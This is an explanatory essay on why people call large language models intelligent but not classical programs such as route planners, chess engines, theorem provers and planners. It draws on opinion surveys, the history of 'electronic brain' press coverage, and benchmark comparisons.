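# Why people call language models intelligent but not ordinary programs, and whether formal criteria explain the difference

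## What is the puzzle about language models and ordinary programs?

Textbooks on artificial intelligence treat reasoning, planning, memory and decision-making as parts of intelligence. For decades, programmers have written software that does some or all of these things, such as chess programs, theorem provers, databases and car route planners, but few people call it intelligent. Many people do call large language models intelligent. These are the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, and until recently they were worse than the older programs at several of the same abilities. The puzzle is why people call language models intelligent but not ordinary programs, and whether any precise definition of intelligence separates the two in the same way.

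The route planner makes a good test case because almost everyone has used one. It stores a map as a network in which points represent junctions and links represent stretches of road, each with a travel time. The map of Western Europe that researchers most often use to test route-planning methods has 18.0 million points and 42.5 million one-way links (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015, *Route Planning in Transportation Networks*).

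The standard way of searching such a map goes back to the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. The program gives the driver's starting junction a time of zero and every other junction a time of infinity. It then repeatedly takes the unprocessed junction with the lowest time, follows each road out of it, and calculates the total time to the next junction. If that total is lower than the time already recorded there, the program replaces the recorded time. Suppose one junction is two minutes from the start, and another is five minutes away by the direct road. If a one-minute road runs from the first to the second, the program lowers the second junction's time from five minutes to three. It calculates the three-minute time from two other times on the map; nobody entered it. When the destination is the unprocessed junction with the lowest time, that time is final, and the program traces the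 route back to get the list of turns.

So the planner stores a map (memory), infers which roads connect and how fast they are (reasoning), finds a sequence of turns (planning) and picks the fastest route (decision-making). It does this far better than a person with an atlas. Plain search on the European map checks about 9.3 million points on average and takes about 2.2 seconds. A quicker method, which adds shortcuts to the map beforehand, checks 280 points and takes about a tenth of a millisecond. Bast and colleagues report that the leading methods all find routes that are provably the best for the map and travel times supplied. The program computes each route rather than looking it up, because a table with an entry for every pair of points would need more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of working memory.

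Computer scientists readily classify route planning as artificial intelligence. *Problem Solving as Search*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, uses route-finding on computer maps as its first example of an agent working out what to do. Elsewhere in the book, Poole and Mackworth say that an agent acts intelligently when it does what suits its circumstances and goals, adapts when these change, learns from experience, and chooses well within the limits of what it can perceive and compute. A route planner meets the first and last of these conditions within its narrow task. It even adapts a little, because with one method engineers can load new travel times for a whole continent in about 0.37 seconds. A basic route planner does not learn from experience, but this does not fully explain why people call only language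 models intelligent, because a language model in ordinary use does not learn in the full sense either.

Before anyone had a working chess program, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that skilful chess is generally thought to require thinking. He argued that a machine that played it well would force people either to admit that thinking can be mechanized or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Researchers later named the second reaction the AI effect, in which people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Shannon did not foresee that people might restrict the concept for chess programs and then relax it for language models.

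### How the two kinds of program work

A classical program is software whose steps people wrote as explicit rules, search procedures or data structures. The proportions vary. A database is mostly stored data, with rules for sorting and filtering it, while a chess engine of the 1990s depends heavily on search. (The date matters, because newer engines often contain trained neural networks.)

In Shannon's design, the programmer writes a formula that scores any position. It gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and then subtracts the same sum for the other side. The program lists its own moves and the opponent's replies to each, scores the resulting positions, assumes that the opponent will pick the most damaging reply, and plays the move whose worst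 outcome is best. A typical position allows about 30 moves, so one move and one reply make about a thousand cases. Shannon estimated 10¹²⁰ variations for a whole game, so the program looks only a few moves ahead and uses the formula to score the positions it reaches. A programmer can inspect every part of this process. If the program gives up a bishop to save a rook, the programmer can trace that choice to the formula, which values a bishop at 3 points and a rook at 5.

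The line between AI and ordinary software is unclear even in EU law. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons", so the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) put ordinary databases and chess programs of Shannon's type outside the Act. Yet the Commission also counts expert systems, which apply rules that human specialists supplied, as AI, and lists search methods among AI techniques. A route planner could therefore fall on either side. The Commission was defining "AI system" for regulators, so its definition doesn't commit it to any view about intelligence.

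Nobody writes out the steps of a language model. Its makers start with a neural network, in effect an enormous formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the formula predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the network produces a probability for every token that might come next. The procedure checks which token came next and sets a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The procedure then shifts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over a vast body of text. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the result is an approximation to how language continues in a given context, not a table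 of stored completions.

To write a reply, the model predicts a token, the surrounding software adds it to the text, and the model predicts again from the longer text until the reply ends. After only its first training, the model continues whatever text it receives, and it may well continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further. They show it instructions paired with good responses, and they turn people's preferences between rival answers into a reward signal. They also reward models for correct solutions to math and programming problems, where software can check the result, and this teaches the models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. This further training changes the same weights that hold what the model learned in its first training, and Lin warns against picturing it as a detachable filter on top.

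To make a model act, engineers wrap it in software that treats some of its output as commands, such as to search the web or run code, and feeds the results back into the text. If one of those commands calls a route planner, the user credits the language model with planning that a classical program did.

A system built on a language model keeps information in several places. The weights hold a compressed, lossy record of the training text, the current text serves as a working memory of limited size, and the software may also look things up in outside files. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so in that sense a language model does not learn from experience. It can still pick up an unfamiliar task from a few examples in the current text, which no route planner can do.

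People play down language models by calling them autocomplete. Lin accepts this as a description of the mechanism but not as a full account of the system, because prediction inside a loop of tools and results can steer a long series of actions. Saying that a route planner "only searches" plays it down in the same way. But anyone can follow the planner's search step by step, whereas a language model's developers can print out every weight and still not be able to say which of them led it to produce one word rather than another.

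### What people judge, why, and whether they are right

Arguments about the intelligence of language models tend to mix up what people judge, why they judge it, and whether they are right. Surveys and experiments can address the first two questions, though causes are harder to establish than opinions. The third question is about the machine rather than the people judging it, so counting opinions cannot settle it unless intelligence is a response-dependent concept like "funny", whose application depends partly on how suitable observers react.

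People talk loosely about machines, so it can be hard to tell from their words whether they judge a machine to be intelligent. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan, 2022) gives the example of someone saying that a phone "thinks we're in the car park". The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing by treating it as though it had beliefs and goals. Shanahan considers it harmless here, since nobody then asks the phone to try harder. Similarly, a driver who says that the route planner "wants" to go through the city centre has not attributed intelligence to it. With language models it is less clear when such words are only shorthand, and Shanahan advises looking closely at how the models work before describing them this way.

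People can also reach a correct judgement for a bad reason. Suppose someone calls a language model intelligent only because it writes well. If good writing is poor evidence of intelligence, that person has a bad reason, but the model may still be intelligent. Likewise, someone who denies that the route planner is intelligent because its workings are familiar may be right, even if familiarity is irrelevant.

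Experts also disagree about whether language models are intelligent. In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), Rapaport sorts the positions people take on the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Some believe that language models have passed and are therefore showing signs of intelligence. Others agree that they have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and a third group denies that they have passed. Only the disagreement over whether they have passed is about how the machines perform. Much of the rest is about what "intelligence" means, and *A Perspective on Large Language Models, Intelligent Machines, and Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) traces the contradictory claims about these systems mainly to different notions of intelligence and knowledge. One such difference is whether behaviour is enough for intelligence. Raphaël Millière and Cameron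 Buckner note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that many courses in the philosophy of AI begin from the view that it is not, and that the processing inside the machine also counts.

### Intelligence and consciousness

Much of the resistance to calling a machine intelligent is about consciousness, the capacity to have experiences such as feeling pain or seeing red. Someone who objects that "there's nobody in there" is making a claim about consciousness, whereas intelligence concerns what a system can work out and do. A newborn baby feels hunger but cannot plan a route. A route planner can, though as far as anyone supposes it feels nothing. Psychologists who study how people rate minds find a similar division between agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel).

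Someone can therefore hold that a language model is intelligent but feels nothing. This is roughly Lin's view, on which current models have real competence at tasks, including a functional kind of understanding, but lack consciousness and human-like understanding. One could dispute what Lin says they lack without disputing their competence. Attributions of intelligence and feeling may still influence each other, since a person who suspects that a program has feelings may be more willing to call it intelligent. That would help explain why people make the judgement, but it would not turn a test of planning or reasoning into a test of consciousness.

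### What could explain the difference

Language is the most obvious candidate for explaining the difference. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Descartes's view that the appropriate use of words was the only reliable outward sign of thought. *LLMorphism* (2026) proposes that, as a rule of thumb, people treat anything that produces fluent and responsive language as though it had a mind. But many route planners also speak, and their stock phrases have not been enough for people to call them intelligent. If language is the explanation, it has to be open-ended language that responds to whatever the user says.

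People may also call language models intelligent because of the range of tasks they can do. A route planner finds routes, whereas a language model can draft a letter, explain a tax form and correct a computer program without anyone reprogramming it between tasks. A phone with a hundred apps also does many things, but each app is a separate program, and people may care whether one system does them all.

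The kinds of mistakes they make may also matter. A route planner that sends a car down a closed road seems out of date or broken, while a language model that mixes up two historical figures or falls for a trick question reminds people of a forgetful colleague. The last possible explanation is that a language model's mechanism is hidden. A few sentences are enough to explain Dijkstra's method, but nobody can do the same for a language model's answer. The route planner is a problem for this explanation too, because most drivers have never heard of Dijkstra and still don't find their planner intelligent. Perhaps this is because they assume an engineer could explain it.

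Language models have all four features and the ordinary route planner has hardly any, so comparing the two cannot show which feature leads people to call a program intelligent. Finding out requires programs that have some of the features but not others, such as a narrow program with fluent speech or a wide-ranging one whose workings the user has seen.

Formal criteria, meaning conditions precise enough to test a system against, could fail to match people's judgement in two ways. First, they may be too easy to meet. If storing facts and finding a path to a goal are sufficient, the route planner counts as intelligent, and so do many other programs. The remedy is to add requirements. Second, the criteria may measure something other than what people respond to, in which case adding requirements makes the mismatch worse. Suppose a criterion scores systems on how close their routes come to the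 best possible, and counts any system that reaches a pass mark as intelligent. The planner gets full marks, while a language model working without tools may sometimes miss a turn and score lower. No pass mark could then include the language model but exclude the planner, and raising the mark would exclude the language model first.

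## Do people really judge language models intelligent and ordinary programs not?

People do judge language models more intelligent than ordinary programs, but the difference is smaller and less settled than the question implies. The public tends to credit language models with a good deal of intelligence, while most researchers who answered a direct question about it declined to call them intelligent. Comparisons with other machines give mixed results. People have also credited ordinary programs with intelligence. In the 1940s and 1950s, journalists readily described computers as brains, although those computers did little more than arithmetic.

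### What the public thinks of language models

For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults in the summer of 2024 to rate ChatGPT on twenty mental capacities, from 1 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). Ten concerned intelligence, including the four abilities in the puzzle (memory, planning, reasoning and deciding) and "intelligence" itself. The other ten concerned experience, such as fear, pleasure and guilt. ChatGPT's ratings averaged 59 on the intelligence items and 12 on the experience items.

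The researchers also checked which ratings rose and fell together, and found the same two groups. People who rated ChatGPT highly for memory and deciding tended to rate it highly for intelligence too. People supposedly don't make this link for a route planner, but the participants rated only ChatGPT. They might have given a route planner a high rating for "planning".

Colombatto and colleagues could partly check whether people's ratings of ChatGPT's intelligence matched their behavior, because the same participants also answered forty questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice really came from earlier participants and was right about 62% of the time, no better than the people receiving it. When the advice contradicted them, participants switched 58% of the time.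 Those who had rated ChatGPT's intelligence highly took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more feeling took it slightly less often. Still, trusting a machine's answers may show only that people think it competent, since drivers follow a route planner's advice without calling it intelligent.

Chen, Kim and colleagues, in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, asked a similar question of 470 US adults with no background in computing. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated language models 4.68 on average for mental capacities such as remembering and making choices, 2.63 for emotional and moral capacities, and 1.66 for a group that included getting hungry and having free will. "Having intelligence" was one of the thirteen mental capacities, and it ranked ninth among participants who had seen no introductory video, below remembering things,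 knowing things, working toward a goal and making choices. So people attribute these specific abilities even to a language model more readily than they attribute intelligence to it. If the same is true of route planners, the two kinds of program differ in degree, and the question is why the gap between "it plans" and "it is intelligent" is wider for one than for the other.

These opinions also change easily. Some participants first watched a video under five minutes long that presented language models as companions. Their average rating across all forty capacities was 3.37, compared with 2.89 for people who watched no video.

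Few of the people who call language models intelligent seem to do so because they think the models can feel. The University of Waterloo publicised the widely repeated figure that two-thirds of Americans think ChatGPT has some degree of consciousness. That figure comes from an earlier survey of 300 people by Colombatto and Fleming, and it counts everyone who chose a rating above the bottom of a 100-point scale. In the 2024 study, 57% chose a rating above the bottom, but the median was 6.

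The figure is lower when people are asked a plainer question. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that about 17% of Americans think some current AI systems are sentient, compared with 18% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. More people saw feelings in AI in 2023 than in 2021, but the number had fallen back by 2026, even though far more people were using the systems.

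### Polls about whether AI can think

YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* reports a July 2026 poll of 1,110 US adult citizens on whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. In the poll, 33% answered better, 25% about the same and 29% worse, so a majority rated AI at least equal to the average person. AI's lead was widest in factual knowledge, where 44% thought it better than humans and 18% worse, but a good database would also do well there. For complex reasoning, 33% thought AI better and 28% worse, and for creativity, 25% thought it better and 37% worse.

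There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The question was worded as if AI thinks, so anyone who believes it doesn't think at all had to answer "worse" or give no opinion. Respondents also used the poll to express their views of politicians. Some 52% rated AI a better thinker than Donald Trump and 51% a better thinker than Joe Biden, with Republicans and Democrats each rating the other side's politicians lower.

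Another YouGov poll, conducted for *The Economist* about seven weeks earlier, found less favourable views of AI. YouGov (2026) asked Americans how AI compares with humans at reasoning and thinking. Among people aged 45 and over, 47% answered worse and 14% better. Younger adults rated AI higher, but more of them still chose "worse" (38%) than "better" (21%), and 27% saw no difference. Opinion probably did not change that much in seven weeks. "The average person" is a lower standard than "humans", which may account for some of the difference between the polls, but it can't explain why the July respondents also favoured AI over humans at complex reasoning.

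All of these questions are about "AI", a word that could cover a route planner but mostly makes people think of newer systems. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports what 5,119 US adults first thought of when they heard the term. Chatbots came first with 29%, followed by robots and science fiction with 8%. Search engines, the closest item on the list to a classical program, got 3%. Neither navigation nor chess reached the 3% needed to appear as a category. A poll about AI is therefore largely a poll about chatbots, and it doesn't measure opinions about ordinary software.

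A sizeable minority of Americans describe generative AI, which produces text, images and the like, as people have long described ordinary programs. *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey report, found that 41.5% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Ada Lovelace said much the same in 1843 about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he designed but never finished. Only about a quarter of the survey's respondents thought that generative AI could tell what is true from what is false.

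### What researchers think

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of researchers in language technology, machine learning, neuroscience, linguistics and related fields. The survey ran between November 2024 and January 2025 and received 303 complete replies. About 29% agreed that current systems based on language models are intelligent, and only 3% agreed strongly. About 31% disagreed strongly. Agreement rose to about 40% for future systems built on similar technology.

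Most of the researchers, the only group here that had to answer yes or no, therefore don't fit the puzzle's premise that people call language models intelligent. Their answers don't show that researchers are more sceptical than the public, because the public was answering different questions. Someone who gives ChatGPT 59 out of 100 for intelligence might answer either yes or no if forced to choose, and several of the researchers complained about having to choose. One wrote that language models have more knowledge and better command of language than any earlier system, but that no threshold separates the intelligent from the unintelligent.

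The respondents also marked which of a list of criteria mattered to their own idea of intelligence, and which of them current systems lacked.

| Criterion | Working definition in the survey | Matters for intelligence | Lacking in language-model systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Handling new types of data and situations | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | Making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks | 83% | 55% |
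| Reasoning | Logical inference | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | Gaining knowledge and skills | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | Solving specific problems in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | Anticipating events and organizing actions by a deliberate strategy | 70% | 58% |
| Goal achievement | Accomplishing defined objectives | 55% | 32% |

Two of the three leading criteria are about coping with something new. A route planner can cope with a new map but not with a new kind of task. It would do much better on lower-ranked criteria, such as solving problems in a familiar domain or accomplishing a defined objective. Researchers can therefore consistently deny that a route planner is intelligent if they think coping with novelty matters more than performance. Reasoning, which ties for second place, is harder to fit into this account because logical inference is what a theorem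 prover does.

About 71% of respondents denied that language models were intelligent, but only 36% listed understanding as something the models lacked. At least a third of respondents must therefore have denied that the models were intelligent without listing understanding as missing. They may have had reasoning or adaptability in mind instead. Consciousness was the item most often listed as missing (63%), but only 35% considered it relevant to intelligence, so it can't be the main reason for the denials either.

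The overall result depends heavily on who answered. About 56% of students and 48% of postdoctoral researchers considered current systems intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers did not, so a sample with more students would have given a higher total. Agreement also varied by field, from about 45% among cognitive scientists to about 14% among computational linguists. People who wanted to build intelligent technology were more likely to think it already existed. Højer and colleagues recruited through mailing lists and social media and mostly reached academics in Europe and North America. Many people dropped out as soon as the questions about intelligence began.

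The survey is also getting old. Language models have improved a great deal since January 2025, above all at reasoning and at long tasks that need planning. Apart from consciousness, these were the two things respondents most often found lacking. Anyone who declined to call the models intelligent for that reason would now have to reconsider, though they may or may not have done so. Students and senior researchers chose much the same criteria but disagreed sharply about whether the systems were intelligent, which suggests that the criteria do not settle the judgement by themselves.

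### Comparing language models with other machines

To show that people judge language models and ordinary programs differently, a study has to ask the same people about both. Højer and colleagues came close, since they also asked their respondents to pick out the intelligent entities from a list. Nearly everyone picked human adults, and cats and ants got more votes than any machine. Language-model chatbots came next, ahead of amoebas and every other artificial system on the list, including self-driving cars, earlier chatbots and "narrow" systems that do one task. Language-model agents, which act on their own, got slightly fewer votes than the chatbots.

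This is the best direct support for the premise, because the question used the word "intelligent" and asked the same people about both kinds of machine. But language models' lead over the other machines was small compared with the gaps between the living things. The narrow systems were also not clearly classical programs, since the survey's examples were chess and protein structure prediction, and the best current systems for both contain trained neural networks. Earlier chatbots, such as those that companies use for customer support, are closer to classical programs because many of them follow scripts that people wrote. Researchers still placed them below language models, even though both produce sentences.

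A broader comparison suggests the opposite. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 US adults rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, a hard drive, an ant, a toddler and a corporation. Each participant saw half of the list, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each item. The researchers measured agency by averaging two ratings, each from 0 to 100, of how far the thing could "make plans and work towards goals" and "exercise self-control".

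Two game-playing programs, AlphaZero and Cicero, scored higher than ChatGPT. AlphaZero is Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, and Cicero is Meta's program for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and break them. Cicero scored 39, the highest of any AI system, compared with 4 for a rock and 94 for an adult human. The two programs' lead over ChatGPT was small, less than half the typical spread of the ratings, but their lead over Siri, Alexa and the Roomba vacuum cleaner was larger. Every AI system scored above the hard drive, whose description mentioned little except storing and retrieving data, and below the toddler.

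Agency ratings are a poor measure of intelligence. Cicero scored clearly below an ant and about level with a toddler, so the toddler must also have scored below the ant, yet hardly anyone believes that ants are more intelligent than toddlers. The toddler's low score is probably due to the question about self-control, which toddlers tend to lack. Participants rated a chess program slightly higher in agency than a language model, but this is weak evidence against the premise that people judge language models intelligent and ordinary programs not.

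The descriptions probably mattered too. Participants read that AlphaZero uses "advanced gaming strategies" to play better than the best humans, and that ChatGPT can hold a conversation, answer questions and provide information. Anyone judging only from those sentences would give AlphaZero more credit for planning. People may change their opinion after using a system or watching someone else use it. Ladak and colleagues cite an experiment by Jacobs and others in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing just three prompts and its replies.

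The game-playing systems are not classical programs. AlphaZero searches through possible moves as Shannon's design does, but it scores positions with a neural network trained on millions of games it played against itself, not with a formula that someone wrote. Cicero, the AI system that people credited with the most agency, is partly a language model. It uses the language model to negotiate and a separate planning component to choose its moves, and it was described to them as able to negotiate, cooperate and deceive.

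In an older study, Hwang and Won asked 36 US university students to rate Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, a robot, "AI" and a computer. The students rated the computer lowest on both agency and experience. This suggests that people put ordinary computing near the bottom, but the evidence is weak because the sample was small. Siri and Alexa also run on computers.

None of these studies compares a language model with a classical program doing the same task. This is a serious gap, because the machines in every comparison above differ in what they do as well as in how they work. Researchers could give two groups of people the same directions from Lyon to Turin, telling one group that they came from a route planner and the other that they came from a language model, and ask both how intelligent the system was. If the language model scored higher, the difference would have to come from what people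 already believe about the two kinds of machine. If the scores were equal, people would seem to be responding to what language models usually do, such as converse and switch between tasks, and not to the label. The experiment would be cheap to run, and would also show whether people refuse to call a route planner intelligent when asked or have just never considered the question.

### When computers were electronic brains

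People have called classical programs intelligent in the past. When the US Army unveiled ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, in 1946, newspapers called it a giant brain. Three years later the American computing pioneer Edmund Berkeley argued in his popular book *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* that a machine can think if it can handle information, calculate, draw conclusions and choose between options. This is almost the same as today's argument from textbook criteria, and Berkeley applied it to machines far less powerful than a modern pocket calculator. In January 1950 *Time* put a Harvard computer on its cover, drawn with an eye, arms and a naval cap, and asked whether man could build a superman. On election night in 1952, the television network CBS used a UNIVAC computer to forecast the result, and its anchorman Walter Cronkite introduced the machine to viewers as an electronic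 brain.

Headlines are weak evidence of what readers believed, but surveys from the period suggest that part of the public took the idea seriously. C. Dianne Martin reviewed these surveys in *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine* (1993). Her title comes from a 1963 survey of American attitudes to computers by Robert Lee, a researcher at IBM. Lee found that people saw the computer as a useful tool or as an awesome thinking machine, somewhat frightening because it could do what a human mind does. The two views were largely independent, so the same person could hold both. Martin put much of the blame for the second view on journalists, who gave readers an exaggerated idea of what computers could do by comparing them to brains.

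Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, similarly changed his mind about a single machine, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which he played in 1996 and 1997. It mostly followed Shannon's approach, combining a very fast search with a scoring formula that people had designed. In the first game of the 1996 match, it gave up a pawn in a way that seemed human to Kasparov, and he wrote in *Time* that he had sensed "a new kind of intelligence" across the table. He then learned that the machine had calculated far enough ahead to find the moves that would win the pawn back. He still saw some signs of intelligence in it, but of an inefficient and inflexible kind. During the 1997 rematch, which he lost, one game impressed him so much that he suspected a person of helping the machine, which IBM denied. Twenty years later, in his book *Deep Thinking*, he compared Deep Blue's intelligence to that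 of a programmable alarm clock.

One chess player's opinions prove little about people in general, and Kasparov had personal reasons to think poorly of Deep Blue. His change of mind fits the AI effect, though by 2017 he had also seen chess programs become much stronger than the one that beat him. Still, together with the press and the surveys, it casts doubt on whether the comparison in the puzzle is fair. People are judging language models about four years after the release of ChatGPT, but they have lived with route planners and chess programs for decades. UNIVAC in 1952 might be a closer match for ChatGPT, because it was also new, widely publicised and mysterious to almost everyone who saw it on television. Some of the difference in how people judge the two kinds of program could therefore come from how new language models are, and it would shrink as they become familiar.

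## Do classical programs really pass tests of reasoning, planning, memory and decision-making?

Classical programs do pass demanding tests of all four abilities. They proved theorems in the 1950s, a short program written by a student later scored close to the human average on IQ tests, and the best planning programs still roughly match leading language models. In every case, though, a person first had to put the problem into a form the program could use, so how impressive the results are depends partly on how much of the work that person did.

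### Proving theorems

In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist, often described as the first AI program. They tested it on *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program searched backwards from the theorem it had to prove for steps connecting it to axioms or earlier theorems. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter, and found a shorter proof than the original for one of them.

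Hao Wang's *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) quotes the programmers' report, which gives the same count. Most of the 14 failures occurred because the program ran out of time or memory. It took 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45, and stopped after 23 minutes without proving theorem 2.31.

Wang, a logician, thought that a fixed procedure would do better than this kind of search, and in the summer of 1958 he wrote one for an IBM 704 computer. It proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes, including reading them in and printing the proofs. Theorem 2.45 took about three seconds. Some of the extra speed may have come from the different computer. But the procedure was also certain to find either a proof or a counterexample for any statement in this part of logic, which the Logic Theorist could not guarantee on any computer.

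Theorem 2.45 says that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. (If it is neither raining nor windy, it is not raining.) Wang's program writes this with an arrow, which means that if everything on the left is true, at least one thing on the right is true. It then removes the logical words one at a time:

1. not (P or Q) → not P
2. → not P, (P or Q)
3. P → (P or Q)
4. P → P, Q

The program removes a "not" by moving the statement that follows it to the other side of the arrow, and removes an "or" on the right by replacing it with a comma. The last line has P on both sides, so it cannot be false, and the program reports that the theorem is valid. If no letter had appeared on both sides, the program could have built a counterexample by making everything on the left true and everything on the right false.

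Another of Wang's programs handled a richer logic that included words such as "all" and "some", and proved about 85% of the more than 150 theorems in the next five chapters in about an hour. If reasoning means logical inference, as it did in the survey of researchers by Højer and colleagues, these programs could reason. However, they were given theorems already written in symbols, and proved them without understanding what the letters stood for.

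### Passing IQ tests

Most people would consider an IQ test a more direct test of intelligence than a logic book. Sanghi and Dowe's *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (2003) describes a program of about 960 lines of Perl code that averaged 96.27 on twelve IQ tests. The average person is supposed to score about 100.

The program uses keywords to identify the type of question. If it finds "what", "which" or "insert" together with a word such as "number" or "sequence", it treats the question as a series to continue. It then compares the series with patterns that its programmer wrote in, such as a constant difference, a constant ratio, or squares. In 7, 10, 13, 16 the difference is always 3, so the answer is 19. The patterns also cover series that many people would have to think about for a while, such as 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19. From the third number on, each is the sum of the previous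 two plus 2, so the next is 32.

The program uses brute force on word puzzles. In one puzzle, printed as "wi..nt", the solver must find two letters that finish the first word and begin the second. The program goes through a word list until it finds letters that fit, such as "re", which gives "wire" and "rent". But somebody first had to retype the puzzle as "2-wi-nt", because the program could not read the printed version.

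Sanghi and Dowe reformatted most of the questions by hand and warned that a small change in wording could make their program fail. The program handled only three of the nine common question types they identified, two of them partially. It could not do number grids, directions, comparisons, pictures, codes or "odd one out". When they could not put a question to the program, they gave it the average mark for guessing, such as a quarter of a mark for a question with four options.

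The average also depends on the choice of tests. Eight of the twelve were by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and the program averaged about 106 on these. It averaged about 78 on the other four, with two scores around 60. Across all twelve, its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5. If a person's scores varied this much, a psychologist would suspect a problem with the testing.

The psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to give computers IQ tests, though he doubted that anyone would accept soon. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied that an undergraduate had already done this with the program, in a project that took a quarter of a semester. They said the project was meant to show that IQ tests do not work for machines, not that the program was intelligent.

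They argue that a high IQ test score is evidence of other mental abilities in a person, but not necessarily in a machine. Psychologists have refined IQ tests for over a century to work on people, and people who are good at continuing number series tend to be good at many other mental tasks. Psychologists can therefore learn a good deal about a person from a few dozen questions. But a programmer can write software that solves the hard questions and fails the easy ones, and there is no natural population of machines in which to check which abilities go together.

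One could instead build the AI effect into the test by picking only questions that machines still get wrong. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare this to a CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Such a test separates people from current machines without measuring intelligence, and it has to be replaced whenever the machines improve.

Making the questions more mathematical did not solve the problem either. In the 1990s Hernández-Orallo helped devise a test made of series, in which the difficulty of each series was the length of the shortest program that could generate it. The Perl program could do slightly better than people on that test too.

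It can therefore be fair to hear about the score of 96 and still not think the program intelligent. The score is evidence of little beyond the program's ability with number series and word fragments, whereas the same score in a person would be good evidence of abilities that the test didn't examine. The same caution applies when a language model does well in an exam written for people, since its success may not indicate other abilities as a person's would.

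### Making plans

Planning is a fairer comparison because researchers have given classical programs and language models the same problems. Suppose a truck and a package are in Paris, and the package has to get to London. A classical planner needs the facts at the start, the facts that must be true at the end, and the available actions, each with its conditions and effects. To drive from one city to another, the truck must be in the first city and a road must connect the two. Afterwards the truck is in the second city and no longer in the first. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the goal. Here it would load the package, drive to London and unload the package.

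That is easy with one truck, but the number of possible situations grows very fast. With ten cities, five trucks and twenty packages, each truck can be in any of the ten cities and each package can be in any of the ten cities or five trucks, which makes about 3 × 10²⁸ situations. A planner cannot check them all, so it uses estimates of their distance from the goal to decide which to check first.

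*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with planners on 360 new problems of eight kinds, such as stacking blocks, operating an elevator and delivering packages. The problems were much harder than those usually set for language models. A popular earlier test used at most five blocks, while the new problems used up to 477, and some plans had more than a thousand steps. Each language model had one attempt per problem and no outside tools, and each planner had 30 minutes, one processor core and 8 gigabytes of memory.

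The researchers also gave the systems a second version of every problem, which replaced all the names, such as "truck" and "drive", with random strings but kept the structure the same.

| System | Type | Solved with normal names | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Language model | 233 | 203 |
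| DecStar | Classical planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |

The best language model solved 11 more problems than the best planner, but this lead could disappear if the systems in each group were combined. The three planners have different strengths and can be run side by side. Using the best planner for each kind of problem would solve at least 253 problems, while using the best language model for each kind would solve at least 247. The two types of system also failed on different kinds of problem. All three planners solved all 45 elevator problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36. Gemini solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, while the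 best planner solved 38.

Scrambling the names made no difference to the planners, because they treat names only as labels. The language models did worse, so they must have been getting some help from the original words. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems overall, but its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. On the four kinds it never recognised, it solved seven fewer than the 141 it had solved before, so memory of familiar puzzles can't explain most of its success.

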